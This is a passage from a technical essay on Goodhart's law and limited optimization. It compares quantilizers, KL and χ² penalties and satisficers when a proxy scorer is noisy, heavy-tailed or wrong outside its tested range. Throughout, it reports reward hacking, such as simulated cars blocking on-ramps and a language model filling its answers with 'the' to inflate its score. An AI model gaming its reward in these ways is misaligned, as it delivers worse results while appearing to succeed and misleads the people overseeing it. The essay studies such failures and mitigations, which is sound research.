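At t = 0 this is the covariance of proxy and goal under the base distribution. If the covariance is positive, a small enough step raises the goal. If it is negative, the first step lowers the goal, and if it is zero, the first step raises the score but leaves the goal unchanged. Strong optimization could still succeed when the covariance is negative or zero, for example if the few highest-scoring drafts are excellent and the moderately high-scoring ones are poor, but limiting the optimization would then prevent the gain.

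The formula holds at every t, with the covariance taken over what the system produces at that t. In the earlier example with a good, a middling and a poor answer, the covariance starts out positive because the good answer outscores the middling one and the poor one is rare. Average true quality rises from 0.74 to a peak of about 0.86 near β = 0.035. By then the middling answer has almost disappeared, leaving mostly the good answer and the poor one. The poor one scores higher, so the covariance turns negative and average true quality falls.

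For a threshold, the corresponding formula is

E[V | U ≥ τ] − E[V] = Cov(1[U ≥ τ], V) / P(U ≥ τ),

where 1[U ≥ τ] equals 1 for drafts that pass the threshold τ and 0 for the others. Keeping only the passing drafts helps if passing goes with higher quality. Raising the threshold a little further helps if the drafts right at the cut-off are worse, on average, than those above it. Adding up the covariances on the right over all thresholds gives Cov(U, V). A positive covariance therefore means that at least one threshold brings a gain, though others may not. In the three-answer example, a threshold of 0.6 raises average quality to 0.88, while one of 0.63 lets through only the poor answer and lowers it to 0.40.

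A designer can estimate the covariance before optimizing by having careful people judge a random sample of the untuned system's drafts, but the estimate can miss rare disasters. Suppose quality and score each have a standard deviation of 1 among ordinary drafts, with a covariance of 0.5, and the boiling advice scores 6 points above average. The advice then contributes about 0.0001 × 6 × (−1,000) = −0.6 to the covariance, enough to make the total negative. A sample of 1,000 drafts has about a 90% chance of missing the advice.

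The two guarantees also trade off against each other. If quality and score follow bell curves with a correlation of r, KL regularization raises quality by r · √(2 · KL) standard deviations. With r = 0.5 and the limit of 0.036 nats that would keep the dangerous draft's probability to 1%, the gain is about 0.13 standard deviations. A 1% quantilizer caps that probability at the same level and gains about 1.3 standard deviations.

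*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that optimizing less strongly would significantly reduce performance, because it restricts all of an agent's planning and actions, and so doesn't expect the safety benefit to justify the loss. This seems too pessimistic for the drafting system. If scores are normally distributed, the best of a thousand drafts scores on average 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and a random pick from the top ten scores about 2.7. The objection is stronger for an agent whose base distribution contains few good actions, since a mild quantilizer would rarely select one.

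### Correlated proxies

The covariance test covers only the first step. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) seeks a guarantee for larger steps. It calls a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the goal is r, with r above zero, over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a system optimized for such a proxy achieves less of the goal than the base policy does. An r-correlated proxy can still be wildly wrong about things the base policy never does.

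Their theorem uses the chi-squared divergence, χ², which is the average, over the system's outputs, of how many times likelier each has become, minus 1. A 1% quantilizer makes every draft it can pick 100 times likelier, so its χ² is 99. With gains measured in standard deviations under the base policy, the theorem is

gain in V ≥ (1/r) · ( gain in U − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ).

The proof splits the proxy U into r times the goal V and a remainder, whose variance under the base policy is 1 − r². The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that moving from the base policy to another changes the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². This limits how much of the gain in U can come from the remainder, and the rest must come from V.

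The same inequality also caps harm, at a level between the other two caps. A χ² limit of 99 would let the boiling advice reach a probability of about 10%. The system that showed that advice 40% of the time while only 3 nats from its base has a χ² of about 1,600.

A system that maximizes the right-hand side of the theorem never does worse than its base policy, since keeping that policy gives a bound of zero, but it may not do better. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case in which a better policy exists but the bound never rises above zero. In these cases, some of the variation in the proxy comes from situations that the policy can't choose. The drafting system has a similar problem. If easy questions get both high scores and good answers, the overall correlation can be high even though the scorer can't rank different drafts of the same answer. The covariance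 that matters is the one within each question, because the system only chooses among drafts for a given question.

In a traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed and the goal was short commutes. Without a penalty, the controlled cars learned to block the on-ramps so that motorway traffic could flow, and the true reward fell from −2,280 under the base policy to −57,380. With a χ² penalty on how often the system reached each situation and action, the true reward rose to −1,150. The usual KL penalty on actions did nearly as well, at −1,330. In a simulation of insulin dosing, however, the KL penalty failed to improve on the base policy, while the χ² penalty cut the losses by about a third. For a language model, the two penalties gave similar true rewards, 16.94 for χ² and 16.81 for KL, compared with 16.37 for the base policy and 9.16 with no penalty.

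These are favourable conditions for all the methods, because the experimenters reported the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, and a developer can't see the true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, make this criticism and propose a successor. Their system assumes that the goal could be any function with correlation r to the proxy, and picks the policy that does best against the worst of them. The worst case has an exact formula. If m is the gain in U, in standard deviations, then

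gain in V ≥ r · m − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − m²).

The subtraction of m² is new. It removes from the penalty the part of the movement that the rise in the proxy accounts for. If a system takes a small step of size s by changing each draft's probability in proportion to its standardized score, then m = s and χ² = s². The penalty vanishes, and the guaranteed gain is r · s, which agrees with the covariance test. At r = 0.5, the earlier theorem guarantees only about half of that.

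For quantilizers, with a strong correlation of 0.9 and bell-curve scores, the formulas give these results, with gains in standard deviations of true quality.

| q | Largest increase in any draft's probability | Gain if quality is also bell-shaped | Guaranteed gain, 2024 theorem | Guaranteed gain, 2026 formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| 0.1 | 10 times | 1.58 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
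| 0.01 | 100 times | 2.40 | −1.86 | −1.78 |

A negative entry means the correlation alone can't rule out a loss of that size. At r = 0.5, neither formula guarantees a gain even at q = 0.5, although the gain would be 0.4 if the distributions were bell curves.

In tests on five tasks, including the traffic and insulin simulations, the policies that Liu and colleagues trained had better worst-case results than those from the 2024 method and stayed competitive on the true reward. The guarantee covers only what the base policy sometimes does. The correlation puts no limit on how low the true reward can be for anything else, and some of the trained policies did things the base policy never does. Liu and colleagues left those runs out of the worst-case scores and reported their frequency separately, so the scores of such policies look better than they should. Training the component that estimates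 the divergence more thoroughly made such runs much rarer. The method also needs a value for r, and no principled way to choose one yet exists. Liu and colleagues tried several values for each task and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin.

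## Regressional failure: selecting for noise in the score

A scorer whose only fault is random error still overrates most of the drafts it ranks at the top, because upward errors help raise their rank. This happens even with very mild selection.

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named this effect in decision analysis, where an executive picks the option to which an analyst has given the highest estimated value. Suppose three options are all worth 0, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the executive will be disappointed by 0.85 on average, even though each estimate was unbiased. A textbook passage in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives a disappointment of about 2 for thirty options.

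The curse is weaker when the options really differ, because the best one is then often chosen for its true value. But it weakens more slowly than the 2006 paper reported, because Smith and Winkler (2007) later traced the original figures to a simulation error. If the three true values lie one standard deviation of error apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 first reported. At three standard deviations apart, it is 0.07, and the executive picks the best option 98% of the time.

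The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse isn't a matter of bad decisions. With three equal options, the executive loses nothing by choosing the one with the highest estimate, and is wrong only to expect 0.85 from it. If a second team estimated the chosen option afresh, its estimate would average 0, an effect called regression to the mean.

### How far quality falls short of the score

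For the drafting system, let U = V + X, where quality V and error X are independent and both follow bell curves. Let b be the share of the score's variance (its squared standard deviation) that comes from quality:

b = Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

Measure everything from its average, and write V = bU + W, where W is whatever part of quality the score doesn't account for. The covariance of W and U is Var(V) − b · Var(U), which is zero. With bell curves, zero covariance implies independence, so W averages zero at every score. Therefore

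E[V | U = u] = E[V] + b · (u − E[U]).

The expected quality of a draft is its score, shrunk toward the average by the factor b. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive the same formula and show that it also holds approximately for errors of any shape that stay within a narrow range. (In their own experiments true reward eventually fell, so noise of this kind can't have been the only problem.)

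If V and X both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, b is one half. A random choice from the top of the ranking gives these averages.

| Drafts kept | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 |
| Top 50% | 1.13 | 0.56 |
| Top 10% | 2.48 | 1.24 |
| Top 1% | 3.77 | 1.88 |

The shortfall is half the score in every row. Selecting the top 10% instead of the top 1% cuts it from 1.88 to 1.24, but cuts average quality by the same amount. The developer overestimates the answer's quality by less, but the user gets a worse answer.

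This is why Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017) advises taking the highest score when noise is the only problem. A developer might still choose the top 10% to guard against the other failures. In this example, doing so lowers quality by 0.64 standard deviations.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this pattern benign. The correlation between score and quality is 0.71 over all the drafts but about 0.30 within the top 1%, and it approaches zero as selection becomes stronger. The score becomes less informative about the remaining drafts, as Goodhart's law predicts, but selecting harder still raises their average quality.

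They also allow the error to be correlated with quality. If c is the covariance of V and X, the shrinkage factor becomes

(Var(V) + c) / (Var(V) + Var(X) + 2c).

The numerator is the covariance of score and quality, so its sign determines whether selection helps, as in the covariance test. Suppose quality has a variance of 1, the error has a variance of 4, and c = −1.5, perhaps because the scorer overrates confident drafts and those drafts tend to be worse. The factor is then −0.25, so each extra point of score goes with a quarter of a point less quality. Limiting the optimization would reduce this loss, but choosing a draft at random would avoid it completely.

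### What the three methods do to noise

Quantilizers, KL regularization and satisficers that draw at random all choose by the score alone. In the independent bell-curve case, W does not depend on the score, so none of these methods can change the average of W. Average quality therefore rises by exactly b times the rise in average score.

The table gives the results for a quantilizer. Under KL regularization, the average score in the same example is 2/β and the average quality is 1/β. Noise doesn't lower the quality reached at a given β. The weight exp(U/β) is the product of exp(V/β) and exp(X/β), so when V and X are independent, the method reweights quality exactly as it would with a perfect scorer. This holds for any distribution of independent errors if exp(X/β) has a finite average. Noise does increase the KL divergence needed to reach a given quality. An average quality of 1 requires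 1 nat with this scorer and half a nat with a perfect one.

With satisficing, a designer is also likely to mistake the threshold for a level of quality. If the threshold is 3, about 1.7% of drafts pass, with an average score of 3.5 but an average quality of only 1.75. A draft that just passes has an expected quality of 1.5. For drafts that just pass to average a quality of 3, the designer would have to set the threshold at 6, which about one draft in 90,000 reaches.

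### When a higher score is no longer better

Garrabrant's advice doesn't depend on the error following a bell curve. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove that expected quality never falls as the score rises if the error is independent of quality and has a log-concave distribution, meaning that the logarithm of its density never curves upward. Bell curves and uniform distributions are log-concave, but the heavy-tailed errors in the next section are not. The condition matters because it ensures that, between a good draft and a bad one, the higher a score is, the more likely it is to have come from the good draft.

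It also matters whether the scorer's errors are independent of draft quality. If a scorer is steady about good drafts and erratic about bad ones, the very highest scores come mostly from bad drafts with large errors, even if the errors at each level of quality follow a bell curve. Gui and colleagues simulated six such scorers, and with four of them, picking the highest-scoring of n drafts eventually gave worse results as n grew. One of those four had a ranking accuracy of 83%. Limited optimization helps here because a moderately high score is better evidence of quality than an extreme one.

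Such reversals seem uncommon in practice, at least for small batches. Gui and colleagues examined 13 learned reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers to each question. The answers in the top eighth by score were correct less often than the average answer in only 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, all in code generation. In four of those six, picking the top-scoring answer out of 32 was clearly worse than choosing from fewer answers or at random. We can't tell from these data what would happen with a thousand answers.

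### Better scores

Making the scorer less noisy raises b. If the error variance in the bell-curve example falls from 1 to 0.25, b rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The top 1% of drafts then have an average quality of 2.38 instead of 1.88. Their average score drops from 3.77 to 2.98 because less of it is luck, so a developer shouldn't choose a scorer by how high its top scores are.

A developer can estimate b from the scorer's accuracy a, the fraction of the time it puts two random answers to the same question in the right order. Assuming bell curves, b = sin²(π(a − ½)), so an accuracy of 75% gives b = 0.5 and 85% gives about 0.8. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) uses the same assumptions to relate a reward model's accuracy to the quality lost by optimizing it. The estimate is less reliable if the scorer has problems other than noise.

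Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining several proxies. Averaging four scorers with independent errors would reduce the error variance from 1 to 0.25. But scorers trained on the same human preferences probably share some errors, which averaging doesn't remove. If half of each scorer's error variance is common to all four, the average quality of the top 1% rises only to 2.09.

### A second measure

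Garrabrant also suggests choosing with one proxy and estimating the choice's value with another whose errors are independent of the first's. In the bell-curve example, the drafts chosen from the top 1% average 3.77 on the first scorer and 1.88 on the second. The second score corrects the estimate of the drafts' value but doesn't improve the selection.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this effect in language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model writes four new versions, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one if it beats the current version on a fixed set of test questions. With 16 test questions, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points above accuracy on 600 questions not used for selection. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The larger set also produced better instructions for sorting questions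 by type, raising the real gain of the smaller of the two models tested from 13.7 to 24.2 points. It made no clear difference on school mathematics problems.

Testing the first and the latest instructions on 64 fresh questions removed the average bias in the measured gain, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points, as much as a typical gain. Hu and Tang also tried keeping a new version only if it passed a statistical significance test. This rule let through fewer lucky rewrites but also blocked useful ones. On the question-sorting task, it lost 7.4 points of real improvement for the smaller model and 12.3 for the larger one, most of what was available.

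A second measure doesn't help if it shares the first one's mistakes. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case where a model predicts outcomes accurately on ordinary data, but the treatment it rates best has no benefit. Splitting the data doesn't reveal the problem, because the model has the wrong form and the error lies where data are sparse. In the drafting system, two scorers trained on separate halves of the same preference data could both overrate a confident tone.

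### Correcting scores with Bayes' rule

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, a probability distribution for the true values set before anyone sees the estimates. Each option's corrected value is its expected true value given its estimate. In the bell-curve example, this halves every score. The ranking stays the same, so the system shows the same draft, but the developer now expects the right quality from it.

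The correction can change the choice when some scores are noisier than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* imagines ten labelled boxes of gold coins. One label reads 50 and is accurate to within a coin. The other nine labels can be off by up to about 20 coins, and the highest reads 60. Those nine boxes hold 45 coins each, so the box labelled 50 is the best choice. A Bayesian correction shrinks the noisier labels more and can put that box first.

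Allowing for noise in the score can also change the choice when a new option competes with an established one. In Hu and Tang's experiments, most rewrites after the first round made the instructions worse, so a small measured gain was probably luck. If rewrites change accuracy by μ on average, with variance s², and independent measurement error has variance e², the best rule for a single round is to accept a rewrite only if its measured gain exceeds −μ · e²/s². Suppose rewrites lower accuracy by 3 points on average, with a standard deviation of 3, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 6. A rewrite then needs a measured gain of more than 12 points. But over whole runs that reused the same questions, a Bayesian acceptance rule ended 2.1 points below a rule that accepted any measured improvement, a difference that could be due to chance.

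*Embedded Agency* gives an example where the Bayes correction removes almost all the noise. Quality follows a bell curve with variance 1, and the scorer adds or subtracts 10 with even odds. A draft that scores 9 is almost certainly a below-average one, with quality −1, that had 10 added. One that scores −8 is almost certainly an excellent one, with quality 2, that had 10 subtracted. Mild optimization does worst here because, without the correction, it selects only on the noise. A 50% quantilizer using the raw scores keeps just the drafts that had 10 added, so average quality doesn't rise. With the corrected scores it rises by 0.80. A 1% quantilizer gains 2.42 with the raw scores and 2.67 with the corrected ones.

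*Embedded Agency* cautions that Bayesian estimates are often intractable, meaning that no feasible amount of computing could produce them. It adds that they are trustworthy only if the prior assigns some probability to the truth, a condition called realizability. For example, a designer who knew that the noise in the last example had a variance of 100, but assumed it followed a bell curve, would divide every score by 101. This would leave the ranking unchanged, so the correction would bring no gain.

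Abram Demski, who wrote *Embedded Agency* with Garrabrant, later withdrew the claim that Bayesian estimates fully solve regressional failure. Demski (2019) argues in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* that the estimates need to be calibrated, so that nobody could improve them by systematically lowering the high ones or raising the low ones. A prior doesn't guarantee calibration, but experience can improve it. If careful readers keep finding that drafts with an estimated quality of 2 deserve a 1, the developer can lower those estimates. This works for scores that come up often, but the developer has too few past cases to correct the estimates for extreme scores that the system has rarely produced.

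## Rare and very large scoring errors

When a scorer's errors follow a bell curve, choosing the highest-scoring draft works because enormous errors are so unlikely that a very high score almost has to come partly from quality. With some other kinds of error, enormous errors are not so unlikely, and quantilization, KL regularization and satisficing give very different results.

### Light and heavy tails

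The tail of an error distribution is the probability that the error exceeds some large value x. For a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, an error above 5 has a probability of about 3 in 10 million, and an error above 10 has a probability of about 1 in 10²³. If the probability of an error above x is instead 1/x³, which is an example of a power law, doubling x only divides the probability by eight. An error above 5 then has a probability of 1 in 125, and an error above 10 has a probability of 1 in 1,000.

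Kwa and colleagues call a distribution heavy-tailed if its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so that eˢˣ · P(X > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every s above zero. Power laws are heavy-tailed, while bell curves and exponential distributions are light-tailed. A scorer that accepts texts of limited length can give only finitely many scores, so its errors can't have a heavy tail. The theory is still a good guide if the errors follow a heavy-tailed curve up to very large values.

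The tail of the error distribution determines whether a high score indicates high quality. If quality and error follow bell curves of the same width, a draft that scores 10 probably has a quality of about 5 and an error of about 5, because two large values are far more likely than one huge one. If the error follows the power law instead, the draft probably has ordinary quality and an error of about 10, so its score is almost no help in judging its quality.

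### A high score at almost no KL cost

Kwa and colleagues prove that if scores have a heavy tail under the base distribution, some policy reaches any average score you name while staying as close to the base as you like in KL divergence. To build one, choose a high score t and raise the total probability of all drafts scoring above t to c/t. This adds roughly c points or more to the average score. The KL cost is at most about

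(c/t) · ln(1 / P(U > t)).

If the scores follow a bell curve, the logarithm is about t²/2, so the KL divergence is about ct/2 and grows with t. If the tail is e⁻ᵗ, the KL divergence stays at c. With the power law it is 3c · ln(t)/t, which falls toward zero as t grows. For c = 10, it is about 0.15 nats at a cut-off of 1,000 and about 0.0003 at a cut-off of one million. At the higher cut-off, only one draft in 100,000 comes from above the cut-off, and the other drafts are distributed almost as before.

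If quality has a light tail, any policy very close to the base in KL divergence must have nearly the same average quality as the base. The average score can therefore grow without limit while average quality barely changes, an outcome that Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. The name is a little misleading, because the user gets drafts that are on average about as good as they would be without optimization.

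KL regularization doesn't have this problem when the noise is independent and light-tailed, as with a bell curve. It reweights quality as it would with a perfect scorer, so quality keeps rising as β falls. Kwa and colleagues prove that it rises without limit if quality itself has no upper limit. But this requires exp(X/β) to have a finite average, and for a heavy-tailed error the average is infinite at every β. The objective then has no maximum, because there is always another policy with a higher score and a lower KL penalty, and increasing β doesn't help.

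The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed β, the score and the KL divergence would more likely both become large, which leaves room for real improvement. They worry more about adjusting β during training to hold the KL divergence near a target. Once the average score is already large, a system under such a limit gains more by increasing the scoring errors than by keeping its answers good.

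In one experiment, researchers trained a small language model with a KL target of 0.5 and a score that included an artificial heavy-tailed bonus for using the word "the". Midway through training, the model still wrote reasonable text but used "the" somewhat too often. Later, its answers consisted largely of that word, and the score passed one billion.

### One flawed draft in a thousand

A simple example shows how the three methods differ. Suppose that draft quality follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that each draft's score equals its quality, except that one draft in 1,000 has a quality of 0 but contains a flaw that gives it a score of 100.

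| Rule | Share of flawed drafts | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 0.1% | 0 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 1% | 1.74 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 10% | 2.43 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.001 | 100% | 0 |
| Satisficer, random draw above 2.4 | 11% | 2.43 |
| Satisficer, random draw above 4 | 97% | 0.13 |
| KL regularization, β = 50 | 0.7% | 0.02 |
| KL regularization, β = 20 | 13% | 0.04 |
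| KL regularization, β = 10 | 96% | 0.004 |
| χ² penalty, coefficient 0.5 | 10% | 0.78 |

The 1% quantilizer can make a flawed draft at most 100 times more likely, so nine-tenths of its output still comes from the best ordinary drafts, however high flawed drafts score. KL regularization at β = 20 multiplies the probability of a flawed draft, relative to an average one, by e⁵ (about 148), but raises the relative probability of a draft one standard deviation better than average by only 5%. A β large enough to keep flawed drafts rare is too large to favour good drafts over bad ones. No value of β gives an average quality above 0.045, and the best attainable average falls toward zero as the flawed drafts' score rises.

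As with the rambling drafts, the quantilizer loses its advantage once q is as small as the share of flawed drafts. A designer who doesn't know how common such drafts are can't be sure that a given q is safe.

The example only approximates a heavy tail, because its scores stop at 100. KL regularization therefore has a well-defined solution, and a large enough β keeps flawed drafts rare. With a true heavy tail, there would always be rarer drafts with even higher scores.

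Unlike a penalty, a hard limit on KL divergence can cap the harm from rare, very large scoring errors. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) notes that a small KL divergence keeps the probability of flawed outputs small if the reference model rarely produces them. In this example, a limit of 0.5 nats keeps the share of flawed drafts below 13% whatever they score. But if they score high enough, the system uses nearly all of the 0.5 nats to make them more likely, and the average quality of its output hardly rises.

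### Penalties on large increases in probability

The χ² penalty does better than KL in the table because it rises faster when a few drafts become much likelier. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) study Rényi divergences, a family of such measures that vary with an order α. At α = 1 the measure is KL divergence, and at α = 2 it is ln(1 + χ²). As α grows, it approaches the logarithm of the largest increase in any draft's probability, which is the quantity that a quantilizer limits. They prove that for any α above 1, a fixed limit on the divergence keeps the average score bounded. The proof covers some heavy tails but not power laws, and it bounds only the score, so it doesn't show that the answers improve.

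The experiments raised the scores from a small reward model to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, keeping the sign. This greatly stretches the highest scores without changing the ranking. Under a KL penalty, quality as judged by a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. With α between 2 and 10, it rose and levelled off. However, all the runs used the same penalty coefficient, and a higher α gives a larger divergence for any given policy, so part of the improvement may have come from a stronger penalty. An ideal quantilizer would have picked the same answers before and after the stretching, because it uses only the ranking.

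Clipping the scores can be even simpler. If the designer of the drafting system lowers every score above 4 to 4, then under KL regularization with β = 1 the system shows a flawed draft only 3% of the time and reaches an average quality of 0.97. Kwa and colleagues agree that a bounded score prevents catastrophic Goodhart, but warn that clipping can be a mistake when the goal itself has a heavy tail. For example, financial returns are heavy-tailed, so a clipped reward would give an AI stock trader no incentive to make its largest gains larger or its largest losses smaller.

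### Selecting above a rising threshold

Kwa and colleagues show that catastrophic Goodhart can also affect the random-draw satisficer, not only optimization limited by KL divergence. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of the accepted drafts returns to the base average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail instead falls fast enough, as a bell curve's does, and quality has no upper limit, average quality rises without limit.

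Quantilizers and random-draw satisficers therefore also lose their gain if they select hard enough, but they can keep much of it if they select moderately. Kwa and colleagues simulated taking the best of n drafts, with n up to 65,536. In most cases, the standard deviation of quality was twice that of the error. When the error followed a bell curve, quality kept rising as n grew. When the error was moderately heavy-tailed, quality rose at first and began to decline between n = 100 and n = 1,000 in five of six cases. In the sixth, it peaked at around n = 100,000. When the error was extremely heavy-tailed, quality never rose noticeably.

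El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study what happens before the limit. One of their cases combines a power-law error with a quality that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose the error is always at least 0.05, and exceeds any larger x with probability (0.05/x)³. The score then has a correlation of about 0.99 with quality. A draft of quality v passes a threshold τ of 1.05 or more with a probability proportional to 1/(τ − v)³, and averaging v with these weights gives

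E[V | U ≥ τ] = τ / (2τ − 1).

As τ grows, the average quality of the drafts kept falls toward 0.5, the average for a random draft. Keeping the top 4% of drafts gives an average quality of 0.96, close to the best possible. The top 1% average 0.93, the top 0.1% average 0.84, and the top one in a million average 0.55. A 1% quantilizer therefore keeps most of the available gain, even though the error is heavy-tailed.

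With power-law errors of this kind, the worse drafts among those that pass a high threshold tend to have higher scores. An error that exceeds x does so by x/2 on average. A worse draft needs a larger error to reach the threshold, so it tends to overshoot by more when it passes. An exponential error exceeds any level by the same average amount. With exponential errors, once the threshold is above 1, raising it further doesn't change average quality. If the errors average 0.5, average quality levels off at 0.66.

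### Benign, weak and strong forms

El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak if the correlation between score and goal disappears among the top-scoring options, and strong if it turns negative. Majka and El-Mhamdi later added the benign form and based their definitions mainly on what happens to the goal.

| Form | What happens to the goal as selection tightens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | It approaches its maximum, and the score stays informative | Quality has a heavier tail than the error |
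| Benign | It approaches its maximum, but the correlation with the score vanishes | Quality and error both follow bell curves |
| Weak | It stays below its maximum | Bounded quality with an independent power-law error |
| Strong | It falls to its minimum | Heavy-tailed error that is largest for the worst drafts |

The power-law example above is strong by the 2024 definition and weak by the later one, because average quality returns to 0.5 instead of falling to 0. The later definition is more useful for deciding whether to limit optimization, because it separates the weak form, where a designer risks losing the gain, from the strong form, where the result could be much worse than a random draft.

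A heavy-tailed error may be harmless if excellent drafts are more common than huge errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that when quality and error both follow power laws and quality has the heavier tail, the correlation between score and quality among the top-scoring drafts approaches 1.

### Errors that depend on quality

Most of these results assume that the error is independent of quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop this assumption and find that the bell-curve case stays benign if quality varies more than the error does. The covariance c between them then can't be negative enough to cancel Var(V), so the shrinkage factor stays positive.

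The strong form can occur when a heavy-tailed error depends on quality. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, quality is never negative and averages 1, and worse drafts tend to have larger errors. When the probability of an error above x is 1/x², drafts that score above 100 have an average quality of about 0.0001. Quality falls even faster with a lighter tail. When the probability is 1/x⁴, the average is about 0.00000001, because in this example an error of 100 then requires an even worse draft.

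Knowing that the scorer is unbiased doesn't help much. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the scorer's error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of quality, but has a heavier tail for worse drafts. Stronger selection increasingly favours the level of quality with the heaviest tail, so the average quality of the selected drafts falls without limit.

A light tail doesn't guarantee safety either. Kwa and colleagues describe a scorer that is exact except for drafts with a quality between −1 and 1, where it adds bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of 2. If quality has a standard deviation of 1, the highest scores come almost entirely from these middling drafts, because the noise reaches extreme values far more often than quality does. Average quality ends up at 1, the top of the noisy range, and stops rising. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but the better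 drafts in that range need less luck to reach a high score.)

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) estimates when this kind of failure begins for questions with right and wrong answers. Suppose the scores of both kinds of answer follow bell curves, the right answers have the higher average, and the wrong answers have the wider spread. Taking the best of n answers helps at first, but the wrong answers catch up at roughly

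n = exp( (difference in averages)² / (2 · (difference in standard deviations)²) ).

If the averages differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.25, this is about 3,000 answers. If the standard deviations differ by 0.5, it is about 7.

### Measurements of real scorers

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. The Pythia-based model's scores for 30,000 random token strings were close to a bell curve. So were Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a chat model, though its scores for random strings were ambiguous. They also searched for strings that Starling would score unusually high. A policy that produced the best of these 1% of the time would diverge from the base distribution by 13 nats, but its average score would rise by only about 0.02 points. If the scores were heavy-tailed, a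 policy could achieve a far larger gain with much less divergence.

This is reasonable evidence that these two scorers' errors are light-tailed, although the measurements were of scores, not errors. The samples are also too small to detect anything much rarer than one text in 16,000. Gui and colleagues prove that a defect confined to the top fraction δ of the ranking has almost no effect until n approaches 1/δ, so a test with smaller n can miss even a defect that eventually wipes out the whole gain. In their simulations, quality visibly declined within 512 drafts when the errors had the heaviest tails. With a much milder heavy tail, quality was still rising at 512, although their theory implies that it must eventually return to the base average.

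Zhang and colleagues also report that widely used open reward models often look roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so they had to stretch the scores artificially. But they found heavier tails when they trained a model to exploit a reward model by producing token sequences that didn't have to be sensible text. Under a KL penalty, very high scores became much more common than a bell curve would predict, and a second reward model's rating of the outputs rose and then fell. Rényi penalties of order 2 and 4 weakened both effects. A reward model can therefore look light-tailed on ordinary text and still give extreme scores to the unusual text that optimization finds.

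*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimated the tail of the scores separately for each of 500 prompts, using 1,024 answers per prompt, and found tails ranging from light to heavy. Scores in that paper run from 0 to 1, and a heavy tail means that many answers score close to 1. The other results use "heavy" in a different sense, so these findings don't contradict them.

The shape of the scores may not be the best thing to measure. Gui and colleagues tested whether the spread of the top scores could predict which combinations of task and reward model would benefit from a limit on n, and it did no better than guessing. The correctness of the top-scoring answers and the scorer's overall ranking accuracy were both excellent predictors, but unlike the spread, they can't be measured unless someone checks the answers.

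A designer who sees quality start to fall must also decide whether to stop there. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* argues that if the goal is bounded, it either moves in one direction as selection gets stronger or reverses exactly once, at a point the paper calls the hacking threshold. The first decline would then be a reliable signal to stop. Gui and colleagues prove the weaker result that quality under best-of-n can't have more turning points than the underlying relationship between rank and quality, which may have several. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's calculations for log-normal error, which is heavy-tailed, quality rises, falls and rises again, though they caution that the numerical results may be unreliable.

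*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that the strong form is plausibly the default under strong optimization, and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. Gui and colleagues' result on hidden defects supports the second claim, at least for optimization stronger than anyone has tested. The first claim goes beyond the evidence, because in their small-batch tests of real reward models, high scores rarely went with below-average correctness.

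## Extremal failure: leaving the range where the proxy was tested

A scorer can be accurate on every kind of draft its developers tested and badly wrong about kinds they didn't test. If it overrates some of the untested kinds, selecting harder brings more of them to the top. Garrabrant recommended limited optimization for only this failure. Each limit does help, but only under a condition that a designer may find hard to check.

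### Two ways to leave the tested range

Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal failure into two forms. In the first, which they call model insufficiency, the same relationship between proxy and goal holds everywhere, but the proxy relies on a simplified version of it that fits well only within the range of the collected data. For example, a straight line can fit a short stretch of a curve.

Suppose the quality of an answer depends only on its length and equals 4 + 0.8ℓ − 0.04ℓ², where ℓ is the length in hundreds of words. Quality rises up to 1,000 words and then falls. The scorer is a straight line fitted to answers of 100 to 500 words, and within that range it is off by at most about 0.1 points. At 1,000 words, the score is 9.9 and the quality is 8. At 2,000 words, the score is 15.5 and the quality is 4, which is lower than that of a 100-word answer.

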